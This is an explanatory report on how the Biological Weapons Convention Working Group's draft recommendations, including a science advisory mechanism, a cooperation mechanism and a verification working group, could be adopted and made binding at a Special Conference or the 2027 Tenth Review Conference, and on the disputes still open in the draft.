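# How the Biological Weapons Convention Working Group's recommendations could become binding: a Special Conference, the 2027 Tenth Review Conference or an extension

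## The Convention, the Working Group and the timetable to 2027

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975 and has no end date, according to the security non-profit NTI. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 190 states parties (countries bound by the treaty) after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, but *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 189 for December 2025.

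The Convention bans anything relevant to it unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. It contains no list of forbidden germs. Richard Guthrie, whose daily reports on BWC meetings go back to 2006, explains this "general purpose criterion" in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) and points out that it covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but a stock far larger than any vaccine work could use up would break the treaty, as would a virus designed as a weapon with the help of artificial intelligence. Biodefence programmes remain legal. Separately, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which the Convention reaffirms, bans the use of biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

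The BWC has no standing organisation or inspectors, while the treaty on chemical weapons has an organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors. According to the United Nations (2025), states parties to the BWC promise to consult one another about problems (Article V), to cooperate with any Security Council investigation of a suspected breach (Article VI) and to help a state that a violation has endangered (Article VII). They must do this without hampering peaceful biology (Article X). The Security Council has never used its power to investigate, the Arms Control Association notes, and any of the five permanent members could veto an attempt.

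UN Secretary-General António Guterres told diplomats in Geneva in a video message on 7 December 2026 that the Convention has no permanent body to assess science and technology, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Governments have tried to fill the verification gap before. A Special Conference in 1994 created an Ad Hoc Group, which worked on a legally binding protocol until the talks stopped in 2001. The United States had rejected the group's work, as Guthrie recounts in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). According to *What's Next*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, states parties largely kept verification off the agenda for two decades after the talks collapsed.

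### Meetings and secretariat

The Convention has no organisation to implement it, so it depends on its meetings. All states parties gather in a Review Conference at least every five years. They review how the treaty has worked, take account of new science, and set the programme of work until the next conference.

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, with 137 delegations. They could not agree on the customary declaration reviewing the treaty article by article, so they dropped it. They adopted a set of decisions by consensus, meaning that no participating state party formally objected. Those decisions, recorded in the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), have governed the treaty process since.

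In the years between Review Conferences, a three-day Meeting of States Parties manages the programme, budgets and organisation. Whether it can decide anything weightier is disputed. The December 2025 meeting closed on the first of its three days without agreeing on its programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Before closing, it fixed the dates of all the 2026 meetings.

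The Implementation Support Unit is the Convention's whole secretariat. The Sixth Review Conference created it in 2006 with three full-time posts. The Ninth added a fourth post and renewed the unit's mandate, both for 2023 to 2027. Both will end unless states parties renew them at the next conference. The staff organise meetings, keep databases of offers and requests for assistance, and handle the reports that states file about their own biological activities, but do not carry out inspections.

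### The 2022 mandate

The most important of the 2022 decisions created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, open to all states parties. Its job is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and to make recommendations. Paragraph 8 of the decisions lists seven topics:

1. international cooperation and assistance under Article X;
2. scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention;
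3. confidence-building and transparency, which in practice means mostly the reports that states file on themselves;
4. compliance and verification;
5. national implementation, such as domestic laws and oversight of laboratories;
6. assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII;
7. organisational, institutional and financial arrangements, including the question of whether the Convention should have an organisation of its own.

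The words "possible legally-binding measures" let governments discuss a binding verification system without committing to one. Delegations chose this wording in 2022 to avoid prejudging the matter, according to CBW Events, and were arguing over it again in 2026.

Paragraphs 18 and 19 go further than the list of topics. In paragraph 18 the conference decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to support cooperation under Article X. In paragraph 19 it used the same wording for a mechanism to review scientific and technological developments and advise states parties on them. The conference committed itself to working towards both mechanisms but established neither, leaving the Working Group to recommend how to do so. Guthrie worried in January 2023 that this was postponing key decisions and that the conference's trouble over consensus would return in the Working Group, as it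 has.

The Working Group must adopt its report by consensus, so a single objection can block it. The group cannot put its own recommendations into effect. Under paragraph 16, an adopted report goes to states parties "to decide on any further action", either at the Tenth Review Conference or at an earlier Special Conference if states request one.

### The three bodies under negotiation

The cooperation mechanism would help states parties share equipment, training and know-how for peaceful biology. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the Chair's October text, proposes a steering group of 20 states to recommend projects, a voluntary fund to pay for them, and a forum of all states parties to approve the programme as a single package.

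The science advisory mechanism would assess developments in science and technology and advise states parties on how those developments affect the Convention. It would pair a group open to every state party with a smaller reporting committee. Speakers at a discussion that UNIDIR reported on in September 2026 agreed that the mechanism should remain strictly advisory.

The new verification working group would be open to all states parties and would discuss, after 2027, how governments could check compliance. Its agenda would include on-site methods, mandatory declarations and investigations. Under the October 2025 draft, it too would only report by consensus, to the Eleventh Review Conference or an earlier Special Conference.

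Paragraphs 18 and 19 keep the cooperation and science mechanisms separate, but they are linked in the negotiations, and delegations have even copied arrangements from one into the other. CBW Events (2025) observed from the August 2025 session that neither is likely to be adopted without the other. A dispute over who may pay into a cooperation fund can therefore delay a science body that nobody opposes in principle.

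### Ten sessions and sixty days

The Ninth Review Conference gave the Working Group fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, sixty in all. The group also had two days in March 2023 for organisational business.

| Meeting | Dates | Substantive days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session (organisational) | 15–16 March 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| Second session | 7–18 August 2023 | 10 | 10 |
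| Third session | 4–8 December 2023 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth session | 19–23 August 2024 | 5 | 20 |
| Fifth session | 2–13 December 2024 | 10 | 30 |
| Sixth session | 11–22 August 2025 | 10 | 40 |
| Seventh session | 8–12 December 2025 | 5 | 45 |
| Eighth session | 9–13 February 2026 | 5 | 50 |
| Ninth session | 17–21 August 2026 | 5 | 55 |
| Tenth session (last scheduled) | 7–11 December 2026 | 5 | 60 |
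| Meeting of States Parties | 14–16 December 2026 | – | – |
| Tenth Review Conference | 2027, dates not yet set | – | – |

Brazil has chaired the Working Group throughout. Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico became Chair in March 2023, and Ambassador Frederico S. Duque Estrada Meyer succeeded him in August 2024 after Damico moved to another post. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists two Vice-Chairs for the tenth session: Ambassador Anne Lazar-Sury of France, who replaced Camille Petit in August 2025, and Irakli Jgenti of Georgia, who has served from the start.

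In 2022 the conference had urged the group to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". That year had some symbolic significance as the centenary of the Geneva Protocol's signing and the fiftieth anniversary of the Convention's entry into force. But half of the sixty days had passed before delegations had a single collated text. Until then they had worked topic by topic under "Friends of the Chair", diplomats who each led on one area. A rolling text combining the results first circulated at the sixth session, in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That left at most fifteen formal days to negotiate a document covering seven topics and two new institutions. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the seventh session closed on 12 December 2025 without a final report. Guthrie judged that this frustrated a clear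 majority of delegates.

On that last day Meyer announced that the group would meet again in February, barely two months later, to keep up momentum. The February session did not add to the fifteen days already allotted for 2026. The plan had been to meet for ten days in August and five in December, but states parties moved five of the August days to February, which cut the August session from two weeks to one.

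Informal meetings do not count against the sixty days. Meyer held six rounds of them, open to all delegations, between 13 March and 5 August 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of his remarks to the ninth session. When he asked the August plenary to confirm passages that delegations had accepted in those rounds, several declined, and the meeting spent part of its first day asking them why. Five formal days remained at the end of that week. Delegates are using them now, in the session that opened on 7 December 2026, to work on a draft whose agreed passages are still provisional.

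The Meeting of States Parties follows directly, on 14–16 December, and one of its tasks is to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, which under the 2022 decision must be held "not later than 2027". States parties have missed such a deadline before. The Ninth Review Conference was due by 2021 but met at the end of 2022 after pandemic postponements. The presidency of the Tenth Review Conference belongs by rotation to the Group of the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States, a bloc of mostly developing countries. The group gave up its turn in 2022 on condition that it kept its right to preside over the tenth.

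States parties lost most of their spare time when the Working Group missed its 2025 target. Had the group reported in December 2025, they would have had all of 2026, with fifteen days of meetings already budgeted, to prepare the new bodies or hold a Special Conference. If it reports in December 2026, it will have used up its meeting days, and the Review Conference will be at most a year away. Meyer warned in August that even if states adopt the recommendations in 2027, they could have to wait until the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032, to carry them out, unless they also agree on interim steps.

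If delegations adopt the report on 11 December, they will have settled what the Working Group recommends, but not who can turn the recommendations into decisions, when, or with whose consent.

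## How a recommendation becomes a binding decision

The science advisory mechanism would have a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, whose participation would need funding. In October 2025 the Chair proposed using assessed contributions, the shares of the Convention's costs that every state party owes each year. The proposal is now in the BWC Working Group's draft final report, roughly halfway to funding the experts' travel. Most of the draft's other proposals must go through the same process before they can take effect.

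### From proposal to provisional agreement

A delegation or the Chair proposes new wording, which stays unhighlighted in the draft, with contested words in square brackets, until delegations agree on it. Plenary meetings rarely settle disputes over wording, so the Chair usually asks one or two diplomats to gather the delegations that care most about a passage and bring back words they can all accept. In August 2026 he announced seven "clusters" of issues to be negotiated this way, and delegations discussed five of them in parallel closed meetings. Some smaller delegations told CBW Events privately that they did not have enough people to follow everything.

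Delegates accepted the line about the experts' costs at an informal meeting on the evening of 10 February 2026, so it went into the draft in yellow, the colour for informal agreement. According to CBW Events, the plenary agreed to the line the next day, and its colour changed to green.

Delegations have agreed to yellow text only informally. It has no formal standing, so they were free to withdraw their agreement in August, as several did. Green text is more secure because delegations have accepted it in a formal meeting, but they did so ad referendum, on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole document. If they never do, no state has to stand by what it accepted. At the end of the August session the secretariat counted 93.5 per cent of the text as green or yellow, but no state has yet committed itself to any of it.

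### Adopting the report

The group must next adopt the entire report by consensus. A state that accepted every paragraph ad referendum could still object at this point, for instance because it did not get the concession it wanted in another annex.

The outcome of a review conference can change substantially on its last day. On 16 December 2022, the last day of the Ninth Review Conference, delegations dropped a declaration on which a committee had spent eleven meetings. CBW Events recorded that they also went through the draft Final Document paragraph by paragraph, deleted one paragraph, amended two others and adopted the rest at 18:14.

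If the Working Group adopts its report, the line on experts' costs becomes a formal recommendation. It is already worded as a decision, because the two annexes on the new mechanisms are draft decisions for a future conference. They begin with "The Special/Review Conference", leaving the choice between the two in brackets, and use the verbs "establishes" and "decides". A conference could adopt them almost unchanged.

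### Where the report may go

Under paragraph 16 of the BWC Review Conference's 2022 decisions, the Working Group's report is to be taken up at the Tenth Review Conference, "or earlier at a Special Conference if it is ..." under a procedure the Third Review Conference set in 1991. The wording gives both conferences the same power to decide, so a Special Conference can settle the matter itself. The paragraph does not mention the annual Meeting of States Parties.

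The group adopts "a report", in the singular, "at the completion of its work", and a conference receives that report. Under paragraphs 18 and 19, which cover the two mechanisms, the group is to make "appropriate recommendations", but neither paragraph mentions a report, a conference or a date. One can therefore argue either that the mechanisms may go to a Special Conference ahead of everything else, or that nothing may leave the group until it has finished all seven topics.

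In 2024 many delegations wanted a Special Conference the following year to adopt the two mechanisms. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), Russia stopped the plan near the end of the December session with its own interpretation of the mandate. In a joint paper, 39 states set out a different interpretation. The two sides will probably have this dispute again unless the group adopts a complete report on 11 December, which would remove the need to settle it.

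If the Working Group fails to adopt its report, the Review Conference could still create the mechanisms, because it will meet anyway and its members can submit their own proposals. In 2022, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a temporary experts group, and Kazakhstan proposed a working group to create an international agency for biological safety. Any state could copy the two draft decisions from the unadopted report and submit them in 2027. However, they would then be only one state's proposal, and delegations could go back on wording they had already accepted.

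### Reopening, decision and money

In CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025), Guthrie writes that even if the Working Group adopts the text, delegations will probably renegotiate it at a Special Conference or Review Conference. He says some delegates had let their focus drift because they knew this. The Working Group's deadlines also put less pressure on a delegation that is holding out, because the group, unlike a Review Conference, cannot start planning as soon as it agrees on something.

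A conference would have to reopen some passages in any case. The October 2025 draft left blank how long members of the Reporting Committee would serve. It had the Review Conference appoint those members but "the Special Conference" appoint the mechanism's first chair, which could not happen if no Special Conference were held. In February 2026 delegations agreed on a paragraph about enlarging the secretariat but left out the number of new staff, which depends on which tasks are kept. Reopening each passage gives delegations an excuse to revisit the sentences around it.

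The conference then makes the decision that turns the recommendation that the costs of the Reporting Committee's experts "should be covered" into a charge on governments, though this does not yet produce any money. In 2022 the conference approved cost estimates for 2023 to 2026 together with its decisions. It divided the costs among all states parties using the UN's scale of assessments, adjusted for the differences between the UN's membership and the convention's. It also noted that UN financial procedures require the money to be received before a meeting can take place.

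Under the October draft, states parties would pay every year for a four-day meeting of the science mechanism's larger group, two three-day meetings of the Reporting Committee, the members' participation costs and three extra posts in the secretariat. The cooperation mechanism's steering group would add four days of meetings. According to CBW Events, many delegates were already struggling to get their capitals to agree to higher contributions. The Chair's draft is meant to make funding more predictable, with a five-year budget, a 5 per cent reserve and payment plans for states that are three or more years behind.

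Only after that can the secretariat invite governments to nominate experts and book a room.

### What "binding" means

Diplomats call several different things binding, and the package contains or points towards all of them.

Of the possible routes, a conference decision has the least legal force but is the most useful in practice. Article XII of the Convention provides for a review conference but does not empower it to impose new duties, and no article deals with budgets or a secretariat. The Implementation Support Unit nevertheless exists by conference decision, and it continues because states parties keep renewing and funding it. The Working Group also exists only by conference decision. Such decisions are politically binding, so a state that ignores one breaks its word to the other states parties but does not breach the treaty.

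The confidence-building measures show the limits of agreement at a Review Conference. States agreed at the Second Review Conference in 1986 to report on their own biological activities, and they revised the system at two later conferences. Forty years later, the Working Group's draft still describes complete reporting as an "ultimate objective" and proposes that states with difficulties file their reports step by step.

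An agreed understanding, by contrast, affects how states read duties they already have. Under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties regarding the interpretation of the treaty". A conference text can be such an agreement if it shows that the parties agree on what a provision means. A decision to hold a meeting or hire staff normally does not show this.

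Transfers of equipment are a good example. Article III forbids states to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and exporting countries cite that duty when they refuse a sale. Six Review Conferences noted that states should not use the article to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. In August 2026 delegations could not agree on a paragraph about this until they rewrote it to recall what earlier conferences had said. The secretariat collects these understandings from the conferences' final declarations. The latest are from 2016, because the 2022 conference adopted no declaration.

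An amendment or a protocol creates new legal duties. Under Article XI, any state party may propose an amendment. Once a majority of all states parties (about 95 at present) have accepted it, it enters into force for those states, and it binds each remaining state only when that state accepts it. A protocol is a separate treaty with its own conditions for entering into force, and it binds the states that join it. Delegates at the December 2025 session pointed out that even if negotiations on a new legal instrument began at once, an organisation based on it would be a decade or more away.

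| Form | How it comes about | Whom it binds | What in the package could take this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference decision | A Review or Special Conference adopts it | All states parties, politically; all receive a share of the bill | Science mechanism, cooperation mechanism, verification working group |
| Agreed understanding | The parties agree on what a provision means | All parties, as a guide to duties they already have | Passages on the meaning of an article, such as those on peaceful transfers |
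| Amendment | A majority of states parties accept it | Only the states that accept it | Compulsory declarations or inspections |
| Protocol | States negotiate it and enough of them join | Only the states that join it | Compulsory declarations or inspections |

Both mechanisms belong in the first row. Neither would oblige a government to open a laboratory or change a law, so neither needs a new treaty. They would also be less permanent than a treaty, because under the October draft the Eleventh Review Conference would have to decide whether to renew each one.

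A conference decision is also enough to set up the verification working group, but it would not be enough for most of what the group might propose. A legal obligation to declare facilities or admit inspectors would require an amendment or a protocol that governments accept. Voluntary trial visits need neither, and the draft encourages states to try some. Delegations disagree about which other measures would have to be legally binding. Some argue, as they did in 2022, that a verification system must be legally binding to be effective. Others think a system with a binding core could also include non-binding measures. Until states settle this, no one can say whether a given verification measure would need ratification, or by how many states.

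### What the rules say about voting

The Working Group cannot vote on its report, because the Ninth Review Conference applied its rules of procedure to the group but added that the group "will conduct its work by consensus".

Review Conferences have more room. *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, which governed an earlier Review Conference, provides for votes on matters of substance in rule 28. Each conference adopts its rules afresh, but they seem to change little: the 2022 conference cited rule 44 for the admission of signatories and observers, and rule 44 covers the same subject in the earlier text. The procedure in rule 28 runs as follows:

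1. Delegations make every effort to reach consensus, and nobody may call a vote on substance until they have exhausted those efforts.
2. If a matter comes to a vote anyway, the President postpones it for 48 hours and uses the time to look for general agreement.
3. If that fails, the conference votes. A proposal passes with two-thirds of the states present and voting, provided that those in favour also make up a majority of all the states taking part.

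The last condition's requirement that a majority of participating states vote in favour matters because abstentions do not count as votes. In 2022, 137 states parties took part, so at least 69 would have had to vote in favour. If all 137 had voted yes or no, a two-thirds majority would have been 92. If 40 had abstained, two-thirds of the remaining 97 would have been only 65, so the minimum of 69 would have applied. A conference of that size could create a new body with the votes of little more than a third of the treaty's members.

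Procedural questions need only a simple majority of those voting. The President rules on whether a question is procedural or substantive, and a majority can overturn the ruling. It would be hard to argue that creating a new institution with its own staff is a procedural question.

In practice, states negotiate until nobody objects. According to CBW Events, past practice would also prevent a Special Conference from producing any result without consensus. The phrase "possible consensus follow-up action" appeared even in the agenda of the 2022 Review Conference. In February 2026 some delegations defended consensus as the foundation of multilateral diplomacy, while others complained that it gives every state a veto. Both descriptions are fair, and governments accept other countries' vetoes largely because they want to keep their own.

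A state that fears being outvoted in 2027 can also act before the conference opens, by opposing the draft rules in the preparatory committee that recommends them. In 2022 that committee took its own decisions by consensus. According to SIPRI, it agreed on the draft rules at a one-day meeting in December 2021, which suggests that no state thought they were worth contesting. They would be worth contesting if a group of states announced beforehand that it meant to use rule 28. At the December 2025 session someone suggested setting the rules permanently, which would remove this opportunity to oppose them.

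### Could a vote break a deadlock?

CBW Events reported in August 2026 that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft and that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. If those two were the only opponents at a Review Conference, they would lose a vote by a wide margin. After four years of negotiation, the majority might reasonably argue for a vote rather than wait another five years for their consent.

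Winning the vote would be easier than funding the new bodies, however. They would depend on assessed contributions from all states parties, including those that had voted no. An outvoted government could refuse to pay its share, and since meetings cannot take place without funds, the others would have to cover the gap or cut the programme. The Convention's reserve, the Working Capital Fund, may lend only against contributions that the UN can reasonably expect to receive, so it could not cover a share that a government had announced it would not pay. Delegations could probably absorb the loss of a small contributor. A refusal by the United States would matter more because it pays the largest share under the UN scale, and it too has objected to parts of the draft.

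Supporters could pay for a science body themselves through voluntary contributions, which the draft allows. The body would then have a weaker claim to represent the whole membership, and governments that already suspect it of serving rich countries would have more reason to.

The outvoted states would also still be members. Under the October draft, the science mechanism's two standing bodies adopt their reports by consensus, although they may record minority views. States parties set up its temporary expert groups by a written silence procedure, in which a single objection stops a proposal. A government that lost the vote in 2027 could nominate an expert, object to every temporary group and oppose renewing the mechanism in 2032. The majority would have to keep voting, or rewrite the draft before the vote to remove these opportunities for obstruction. Such a rewrite seems unlikely, since some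 delegations want more consensus in the new bodies.

A vote on science advice would also set a precedent, and the states that want it may not want votes on everything else. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves which sales of biological equipment to refuse, and many importing countries regard such refusals as a breach of Article X. Once a Review Conference has voted on one matter of substance, nothing in rule 28 would stop a different two-thirds majority from voting on export refusals. Western governments have been among the strongest supporters of the mechanisms, but they have a good deal to lose from such a vote.

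A vote would also weaken the legal effect of the result. Under the Vienna Convention, an understanding about what the Biological Weapons Convention means counts because the parties agree on it. If several parties have just voted against it, they can credibly argue that no such agreement exists. That could make a statement on what Article III permits nearly worthless, but it hardly matters for the creation of a committee, which does not involve interpreting the treaty.

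A vote would help least with verification. A majority could set up the working group over objections, but the objectors could then block its report, which would again need consensus. A majority also cannot bind a state to an amendment or protocol that the state has not accepted. A verification system without Russia, for example, might still be useful to its members, but it would not let them check Russia's compliance.

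A vote is therefore a plausible last resort for the science mechanism, if its supporters will fund it and vote again when the mandate runs out. The voting rule may be more useful as a threat. A President who announced that the 48 hours had begun would force a lone blocking government to choose between a compromise and a public defeat. This only works if the other delegations believe the majority would actually vote, and states parties' behaviour so far gives them little reason to believe it.

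## What the draft final report still leaves open, and what governments want from it

The majority would not need to threaten a vote in 2027 if the Working Group adopted its report by 11 December, and the group appears close to agreement. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the secretariat circulated the latest known draft, Rev.7, on 27 August, with 93.5 per cent of its text in green or yellow. At the draft's December 2025 length of 29 pages, the unsettled text would fill about two pages. Delegates have argued over that text all year, and over some of its subjects for decades.

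### What the percentages count

The Chair and the secretariat have given several figures for progress, and the figures count different things.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | page 15 of 29 | Pages read through once, agreed or not |
| 9 February 2026 | about 60% | Green and yellow |
| 11 February | about 70% | Green |
| 13 February | 75% | Green and yellow |
| 18 August | 90.6% | Green |
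| 20 August | 91.8% | Text the Chair called "agreed" |
| 21 August, afternoon | 93.1% | Green |
| 21 August, close | 93.5% | Green and yellow |
| 21 August, close | 98.2% | Green, yellow and bracketed |

CBW Events recorded after the fourth day of the December 2025 session that delegates had read half of the draft, but they had not agreed on all of what they had read. The biggest increase in green text, from 75 per cent in February to 90.6 per cent in August, came mostly from the Chair's informal rounds and the opening day of the August session, when the plenary confirmed most of the results of those rounds. Progress then slowed, and green text grew by about two and a half percentage points between Tuesday morning and Friday afternoon.

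The last figure in the table, 98.2 per cent, is the least useful because it measures only how much of the report has been drafted, including bracketed wording that is still contested. Comparing the 93.1 and 93.5 per cent figures is more informative. The Chair, Frederico Meyer, gave them within about an hour of each other, according to the United Nations transcript, and if both are right, hardly any yellow text was left. Meyer made quick gains at the start of the February and August sessions by turning yellow paragraphs green. He can do that in December only if informal talks in the autumn produced more yellow text.

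A high share is also a poor guide to the remainder because Meyer set aside the hardest subjects. On the first day in August he removed the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting from discussion, and on the second day he also set aside sanctions. The plenary then worked on nearly everything else, so the percentage was bound to rise.

The disputed passages are also short. On 18 August delegates accepted a paragraph under which the Review Conference would decide whether to renew the science mechanism, except for the words "by consensus". Those two words barely affect the percentage of text agreed, but they would let one government end the mechanism by objecting to its renewal.

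Even green text can rest on a misunderstanding. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript of that afternoon, shows Meyer asking whether he could remove the brackets from a paragraph on the science body's annual report. Nobody objected, and he declared it agreed. South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and Panama had thought he was deleting the bracketed phrase, "for consideration by the Review Conference", and then realised he had kept it. Russia pointed out that he had promised not to reopen green text. "We just lost half an hour for nothing," Meyer said. Two days later he told delegates he had no doubt that they would reopen green text in December.

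Not every unagreed passage marks a real disagreement. On 18 August Russia declined to confirm a sentence about a list of up to ten substitute experts, though it had no objection to the sentence, because it was waiting for other delegations to confirm a paragraph it wanted elsewhere. Two days later India, which was mediating on sanctions, said that delegations in general could not be seen to give way on one subject before they knew what they would get on the others. The last few per cent may therefore be agreed together or not at all. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events notes that final compromises come only when time is very short, and that other negotiations have failed because too much was left for the last days.

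### Sanctions and export denials

Many developing countries want the report to address "unilateral coercive measures", which in practice means economic and trade sanctions, along with refusals to license exports of biological equipment. Exporting countries resist this. In August, India and Norway took on the task of finding a compromise, and Guthrie thought this was probably the hardest of the Working Group's issues.

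They avoided the contested term and borrowed wording that governments had accepted before. For Annex I, which lists measures under the seven topics, India proposed a paragraph on "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers of knowledge, technology, equipment and materials. India told the plenary that it had deliberately kept the phrase vague. One sub-paragraph drew on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the other on the Sixth, Seventh and Eighth BWC Review Conferences.

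The first would urge states to carry out the Convention without hampering one another's development or cooperation in biology "for purposes not prohibited". Cuba preferred "for peaceful purposes", the phrase in Article X. Meyer objected that nobody had defined a peaceful purpose. But Iran backed Cuba, no one continued to object, and the plenary accepted the change on 20 August.

The second sub-paragraph would call on states to keep their national rules on transfers consistent with something, and delegations disagreed about what. The United Nations transcript for that day records these versions:

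- India and Norway proposed "the objectives and provisions of the Convention", and Germany, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia wanted to stay with that.
- Russia wanted simply "the Convention", which the United States supported.
- China wanted "Article X of the Convention", with Iran's support, and later offered to mention the whole Convention and "particularly" Article X.
- Iran also wanted to name export control regimes among the rules that must be consistent.
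- The United States proposed a further sub-paragraph noting that national controls on transfers help to prevent proliferation.

An importing country could use a test based on Article X alone to argue that a refused licence breaches the Convention. If the test covered the whole Convention, the exporter could answer by citing Article III's ban on assistance. France said it could not see how a state could comply with the whole Convention but not with Article X. Uganda said that equipment sent to fight a suspicious outbreak might move under Article VII, a case that a reference to Article X alone would leave out.

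By the end of the week, delegates had accepted the opening paragraph and one sub-paragraph. The sub-paragraph still open is almost certainly the second, since the plenary had already settled the first.

A companion text in Annex II concerns the cooperation mechanism's Advisory Group, the forum open to all states. India and Norway wanted it to discuss "opportunities and obstacles" in international cooperation. Australia preferred "challenges" to "obstacles". Cuba, Belarus and Iran offered to use both words, and India pointed out that "opportunities and obstacles" already appeared in green elsewhere in the report. In the text on the screen, the group "should" also produce a factual report on cooperation. The United States and Germany wanted "may", Iran wanted "will", and France suggested keeping all three for now. "May" would let the group decide not to report, while "will" would give importing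 countries a regular occasion to put their complaints about refused exports on record. The US delegate said the concern was the implications of reporting.

### Consensus inside the new bodies

The words "by consensus" recur in the two annexes that would create the mechanisms. They would govern how the Review Conference chooses the science body's broad themes and renews the mandate, and how states appoint the mechanism's officers.

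In February several delegates wanted to strike "by consensus" where it applied to the Review Conference, because the Working Group would otherwise be telling a higher body how to make its decisions. Their objection is reasonable. A government that writes the phrase into the founding decision makes it much harder for others to use the Review Conference's voting rule on the mechanism later.

Delegations are closer to agreement on the experts' own reports. According to CBW Events, some asked in February for reports by consensus, but many of them could accept a report that set out the experts' differing views. Meyer was among those who recognised that reaching a scientific finding is different from making a political decision.

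The only approach that has worked so far is to agree on the text around the words "by consensus". On 21 August Pakistan, which was leading the talks on the science mechanism, brought back two paragraphs on the membership of the Reporting Committee, and the plenary accepted both without the disputed words. It did not agree on a third paragraph. Russia wanted the whole paragraph in brackets because it regarded both sentences as tied to the consensus principle, while Germany wanted brackets only around "by consensus". Russia then preferred to return to the Chair's earlier version, and Pakistan withdrew its compromise but promised to keep a record of it.

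### What the annual meeting may do

Delegates agree that the Meeting of States Parties should continue after 2027. They disagree on whether it should oversee the new mechanisms and make decisions about them between Review Conferences, or leave all such decisions to the Review Conference.

Supporters of a stronger annual meeting can cite a precedent. The Eighth Review Conference, in 2016, could not agree on a programme of work and handed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020. In February some delegates asked what would happen if a future Review Conference failed to agree on a matter such as the membership of the science body. Unless the annual meeting could decide instead, the body could be inactive for five years.

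In August, governments disagreed over how often the Reporting Committee should report and to which meeting. The draft had the committee write an annual report and, in the year before a Review Conference, a consolidated one. Russia argued that all the reports should go to the Review Conference, citing Article XII, which makes the review of new science part of that conference's task. It therefore wanted to delete the consolidated report as superfluous. The United States proposed amending the paragraph so that a report went to the Meeting of States Parties every year, which Iran and Cuba opposed. The United Kingdom said that a science body would lose much of its value if it saved up five annual reports for one conference. Germany, Panama and Singapore also wanted yearly reporting.

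Meyer had immediately suggested resolving this by writing "States Parties" without naming the meeting. The US delegate preferred to name it. Niger suggested combining annual reports with a consolidated one. A day later, the small group led by Pakistan agreed on an arrangement very close to Meyer's and Niger's ideas. The Review Group, the larger of the two science bodies, will report to states parties each year, and the Review Conference will receive a five-year compilation. The plenary accepted this.

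The solution gets the information to governments on time and avoids the question of who may act on it. States parties still disagree about whether the annual meeting can set up temporary expert groups, fill gaps the Review Conference leaves or adjust the mechanisms. Delegates settled one small case by avoiding the question in a similar way. If a seat on the Reporting Committee falls vacant, states parties will meet "informally" to choose a replacement, which also saves the cost of a formal meeting.

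### Who may pay into the cooperation fund

The draft final report leaves open whether donors that are not states parties may contribute to the cooperation mechanism's voluntary fund. The main donor affected is the European Union. The Netherlands told the August session that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

The United States refused to remove the brackets around wording that would allow money from outside the membership. Every other delegation that spoke on the point in plenary on 18 August wanted a wider pool of donors. India had said the day before that the money was originally to come from assessed contributions, and that supporters gave that up to win consensus. It thought the text now had to balance the need to attract donors against care about where the money comes from.

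Donors' influence is another difficulty. In February delegates discussed giving observer seats on the Steering Group to any state party that contributed more than 10 per cent of the fund's annual target, and to other donors that contributed at least 20 per cent. Some delegates thought this would give donors too much influence, while others thought few would contribute without it. Russia also objected because it has long opposed letting observers speak at BWC meetings.

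Delegates tried several fixes in August. One was to let donors send the Steering Group written submissions instead of giving them a right to speak. India suggested seating outside donors in the larger Advisory Group, which would keep the Steering Group small. Canada and South Africa, which led the small group, split the paragraph on contributions in two and found some interest in rewriting the one on the Steering Group from scratch. On the last day South Africa reported no consensus and asked to continue over the autumn.

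The mechanism's need for money is the strongest reason to expect a deal here. Developing countries would lose the most if the fund were empty, and only one delegation objected to outside donors.

### "Legally binding" verification

Delegations agree in principle on the verification working group, but not on how to describe what it may discuss.

The Chair's text used the 2022 phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which reopened the argument over legal force in February. Bastiaan Blaauw of the Netherlands consulted delegations during a break and concluded that the Chair's original paragraph was still the best basis. In August the United States again raised questions about the phrase. India wanted to add that any arrangement must apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all states parties.

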